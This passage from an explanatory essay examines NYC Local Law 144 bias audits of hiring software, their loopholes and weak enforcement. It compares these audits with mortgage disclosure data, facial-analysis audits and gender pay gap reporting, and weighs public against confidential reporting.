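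Suppose software selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and the sex of another 60 applicants is unknown. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 0.90. If all 60 were women and the software rejected them, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.31.

Under this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios they could check might really be below 0.8. When they instead spread the unknown applicants across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show that a published ratio of 0.9 may be weak evidence of fairness, but neither is an estimate of how many tools have an adverse impact.

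Pooling data from several employers can also hide a gap at one of them, as the combined ratio did with pymetrics. An employer can use an audit based on other companies' data if it has contributed its own or has never used the software. Gerchick and colleagues usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit. They also found apparently identical results in reports posted by different employers, including JetBlue and Pfizer. They could not identify the job in 62% of audits.

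About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. Some auditors produced it with a random number generator. Random scores put every group above the median equally often on average, however the software treats real people, so an audit based on them cannot show whether the software discriminates.

The median may be the wrong cut-off. In the earlier example, the model's ratio falls to 0.69 when the employer interviews only the top scorers. With equal numbers of men and women, the ratio in an audit at the median would be about 0.85.

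Auditors also have a lot of freedom in other respects. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules do not settle how an auditor should get access to the software or interpret the evidence. An audit can also leave out certain periods, as long as the employer discloses this. An auditor might use that freedom to exclude faulty records, but a less honest one might use it to exclude a year with bad results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who built software for these audits at the audit firm Eticas, list data requirements, the groups covered and the reliability of data among the areas that need attention.

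### Does anyone enforce the law?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints. This was unlikely to work well, because applicants rarely know that software has scored them, let alone how much weight the employer gave the score.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged its enforcement ineffective. The Comptroller's staff had made test complaints by phone to the city's 311 helpline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of these calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

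The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. Even though these were only potential violations, the difference suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The review also could not identify employers that hadn't published an audit, because it covered only companies that had.

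The department replied that it had no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence means little because so few channels for complaints work. Timko and Schmidt report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consulting firm that sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect strict enforcement.

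Sources disagree about whether the department can act without a complaint. Wright and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, whereas the Comptroller concluded that it can but rarely does. The department's own review of 32 companies suggests that it can at least check what employers publish.

In January 2026, the city got a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and the department a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes hidden fees and subscription traps as their first targets. The department also acted early to protect job seekers, but its *DCWP Takes Action to Protect Job Seekers* (2026) concerns predatory employment agencies, more than 270 of which received compliance notices.

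By the autumn, AI had become a higher priority. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine set out a strategy that stresses enforcing existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring software they use. Still, no fine under Local Law 144 seems to have become public by early December 2026. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers not to assume they are safe because enforcement has been quiet, since a structured review could expose violations that individual complaints do not.

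So far, Local Law 144 has required publication with almost no enforcement, so its results are better evidence about that combination than about publication in general.

### What mortgage records have revealed

US mortgage lenders have reported to the government for much longer. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, most of them must submit data on their lending, and since 1990 the data have included each applicant's race, sex and income and whether the lender approved the loan. Anyone can download a public version. The duty applies however the lender decides applications, so a lender cannot avoid reporting by giving its software less weight, as an employer in New York can.

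Journalists helped bring about the 1990 change. In 1988, the Atlanta Journal-Constitution used the records then available to show that local banks lent much less in Black neighbourhoods than in comparable white ones. Congress expanded the reporting the following year. The Justice Department investigated lenders in Atlanta and in 1992 settled a discrimination case against one of them, Decatur Federal. Regulators still use the data to choose which lenders to examine, for example by comparing how many applications competing banks receive from minority neighbourhoods.

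The first data on individual applicants showed that lenders refused Black and Hispanic applicants far more often than white ones, but did not include credit histories. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston therefore asked local lenders for the missing details. The gap shrank considerably but did not disappear when the bank's researchers accounted for these. Economists then argued for years over errors in the data and factors the researchers might have missed.

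A similar dispute followed in 2021, when the news organisation The Markup found large racial gaps in refusals after adjusting for the factors in the public data. Lenders objected that the analysis left out credit scores. They have had to report these scores since 2018, but the public data omit them, along with the recommendations of automated underwriting systems, to protect borrowers' privacy. Bhutta and colleagues were later able to explain most of the gap using the confidential records.

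The public mortgage records were useful for deciding where to look for discrimination, but they measured its extent poorly. They can exaggerate it because they omit risk factors, and they can miss it when a lender discourages people from applying. They do not show which borrowers repaid, so nobody can use them alone to check whether a model is calibrated. They also do not cover credit cards and car loans, where federal protection against indirect discrimination is now weakest.

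It is harder to tell whether reporting has made lenders fairer. Nearly all large lenders report, so there is no good comparison group, and lending has changed in many other ways since 1975. But researchers have used the data for decades to test and correct one another's claims, which they cannot do with the scattered New York audits.

### Do organisations improve when others can see their results?

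The best-known evidence about publicly naming companies comes from face analysis, not hiring or credit. In 2018, Buolamwini and Gebru published tests of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. All three products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the tests on new versions and found that all three companies had reduced their errors, most of all for darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named, did worse on the same photographs than the three named companies.

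The timing and the comparison suggest that publicity helped. But there were only five companies, so other differences between them could explain part of the result, and the three named companies may have improved partly because they knew which kind of test to expect. Conditions were also unusually favourable. Outsiders could test the products without permission, every photograph had a clear right answer, and fewer errors made the product better for everyone. An applicant cannot test an employer's ranking this way, and narrowing a gap in hiring may require trade-offs.

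Gender pay gap reporting is closer to hiring because it concerns employers and their staff. Since 2017, British employers with at least 250 employees have had to publish the difference between men's and women's average pay. Blundell (2021), in *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements*, compared employers just above the 250-employee threshold with otherwise similar employers just below it. The gap narrowed at the employers that had to report, mainly because men's pay grew more slowly.

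*Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?* (Bennedsen and colleagues, 2022) found much the same in Denmark, where employers reported to their own employees, not to the public. *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas and colleagues, 2023) found no clear effect in Austria, where employees also received the reports internally and had to keep them confidential. Reporting can therefore work without full publicity, but does not always.

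These studies have better comparison groups than any study of bias audits, but they concern pay, which an employer can see and change directly, while a gap in a model's results may have causes that are hard to find. The British and Danish results also suggest that a gap can narrow without anyone in the disadvantaged group being better off. Suppose software selects 60 of 200 men and 42 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.70. If the employer selects only 50 men and the same 42 women, the ratio rises to 0.84, but no more women get interviews. Published figures should therefore include the number of people selected as well as the ratio. Local Law 144 does not require that number, but for software that selects candidates, readers can calculate it from the number of applicants and the selection rate.

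### Should organisations report in public or in confidence?

Suppliers often object that publication would reveal trade secrets. This is a good reason to withhold source code and the exact weight of each input, which applicants could also use to tailor their résumés. The objection is weak for selection rates, because a competitor could learn very little from them about how a model works.

A more serious objection is that organisations will improve the reported figure without reducing discrimination. They can choose favourable data, combine jobs or describe their use of the software in a way that avoids the law. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public register and a standard format, and would require employers to keep old audits available. Several employers or auditors had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Wright and colleagues would base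 the law's coverage on what the software does, such as ranking applicants, rather than on how much weight the employer claims to give it. These changes would make omissions easier to spot, although an organisation could still choose favourable data.

The hardest objection to answer is the fear of lawsuits. Under Local Law 144, an employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 has to publish evidence that a rejected applicant could use against it, while an employer that publishes nothing risks only a small fine that the city has hardly ever tried to collect. A cautious lawyer might well advise an employer not to publish, or not to test at all. The employers that paid for audits and did not post them may have received such advice.

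Legislators could respond by creating a safe harbour, which would give legal protection to employers that test their software and publish the results. A broad safe harbour would be dangerous, because an employer could publish a bad result every year and keep using the software. A narrower version might protect an employer for a short period after it finds a gap, provided it corrects the fault or switches to a fairer model in that time. Applicants who had already lost an interview should keep their right to sue. Stricter enforcement would also help, since staying silent is attractive mainly because employers risk so little by it.

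Confidential reporting to a regulator avoids much of this conflict. Organisations can hand over more detailed data than they could safely publish, including credit scores and results for individual jobs, and data on small groups poses less of a privacy problem. It also fits what lenders told Black and colleagues, that regular examinations had motivated more fairness work than lawsuits had. The EU has chosen this approach for its fundamental rights impact assessments, which deployers will report to a market surveillance authority.

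However, a confidential system depends entirely on the regulator reading the reports and acting on them. Because New York's audits were public, outsiders could discover that the department had missed problems. The 32 companies the department reviewed came from lists compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. If employers had filed the same documents confidentially, the Comptroller could still have examined them, but journalists, researchers and applicants could not have.

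Under the mortgage system, regulators receive full records and the public receives a reduced version. A similar system for hiring could require every large employer to report applicants and selections for each type of job, whether software or a recruiter made the choice. The regulator would receive the detailed records, and the public would see results for groups large enough to give meaningful figures. Including recruiters would remove the incentive to reclassify software. It would also let applicants compare a program with the people who would otherwise read their résumés, which Local Law 144 does not let them do.
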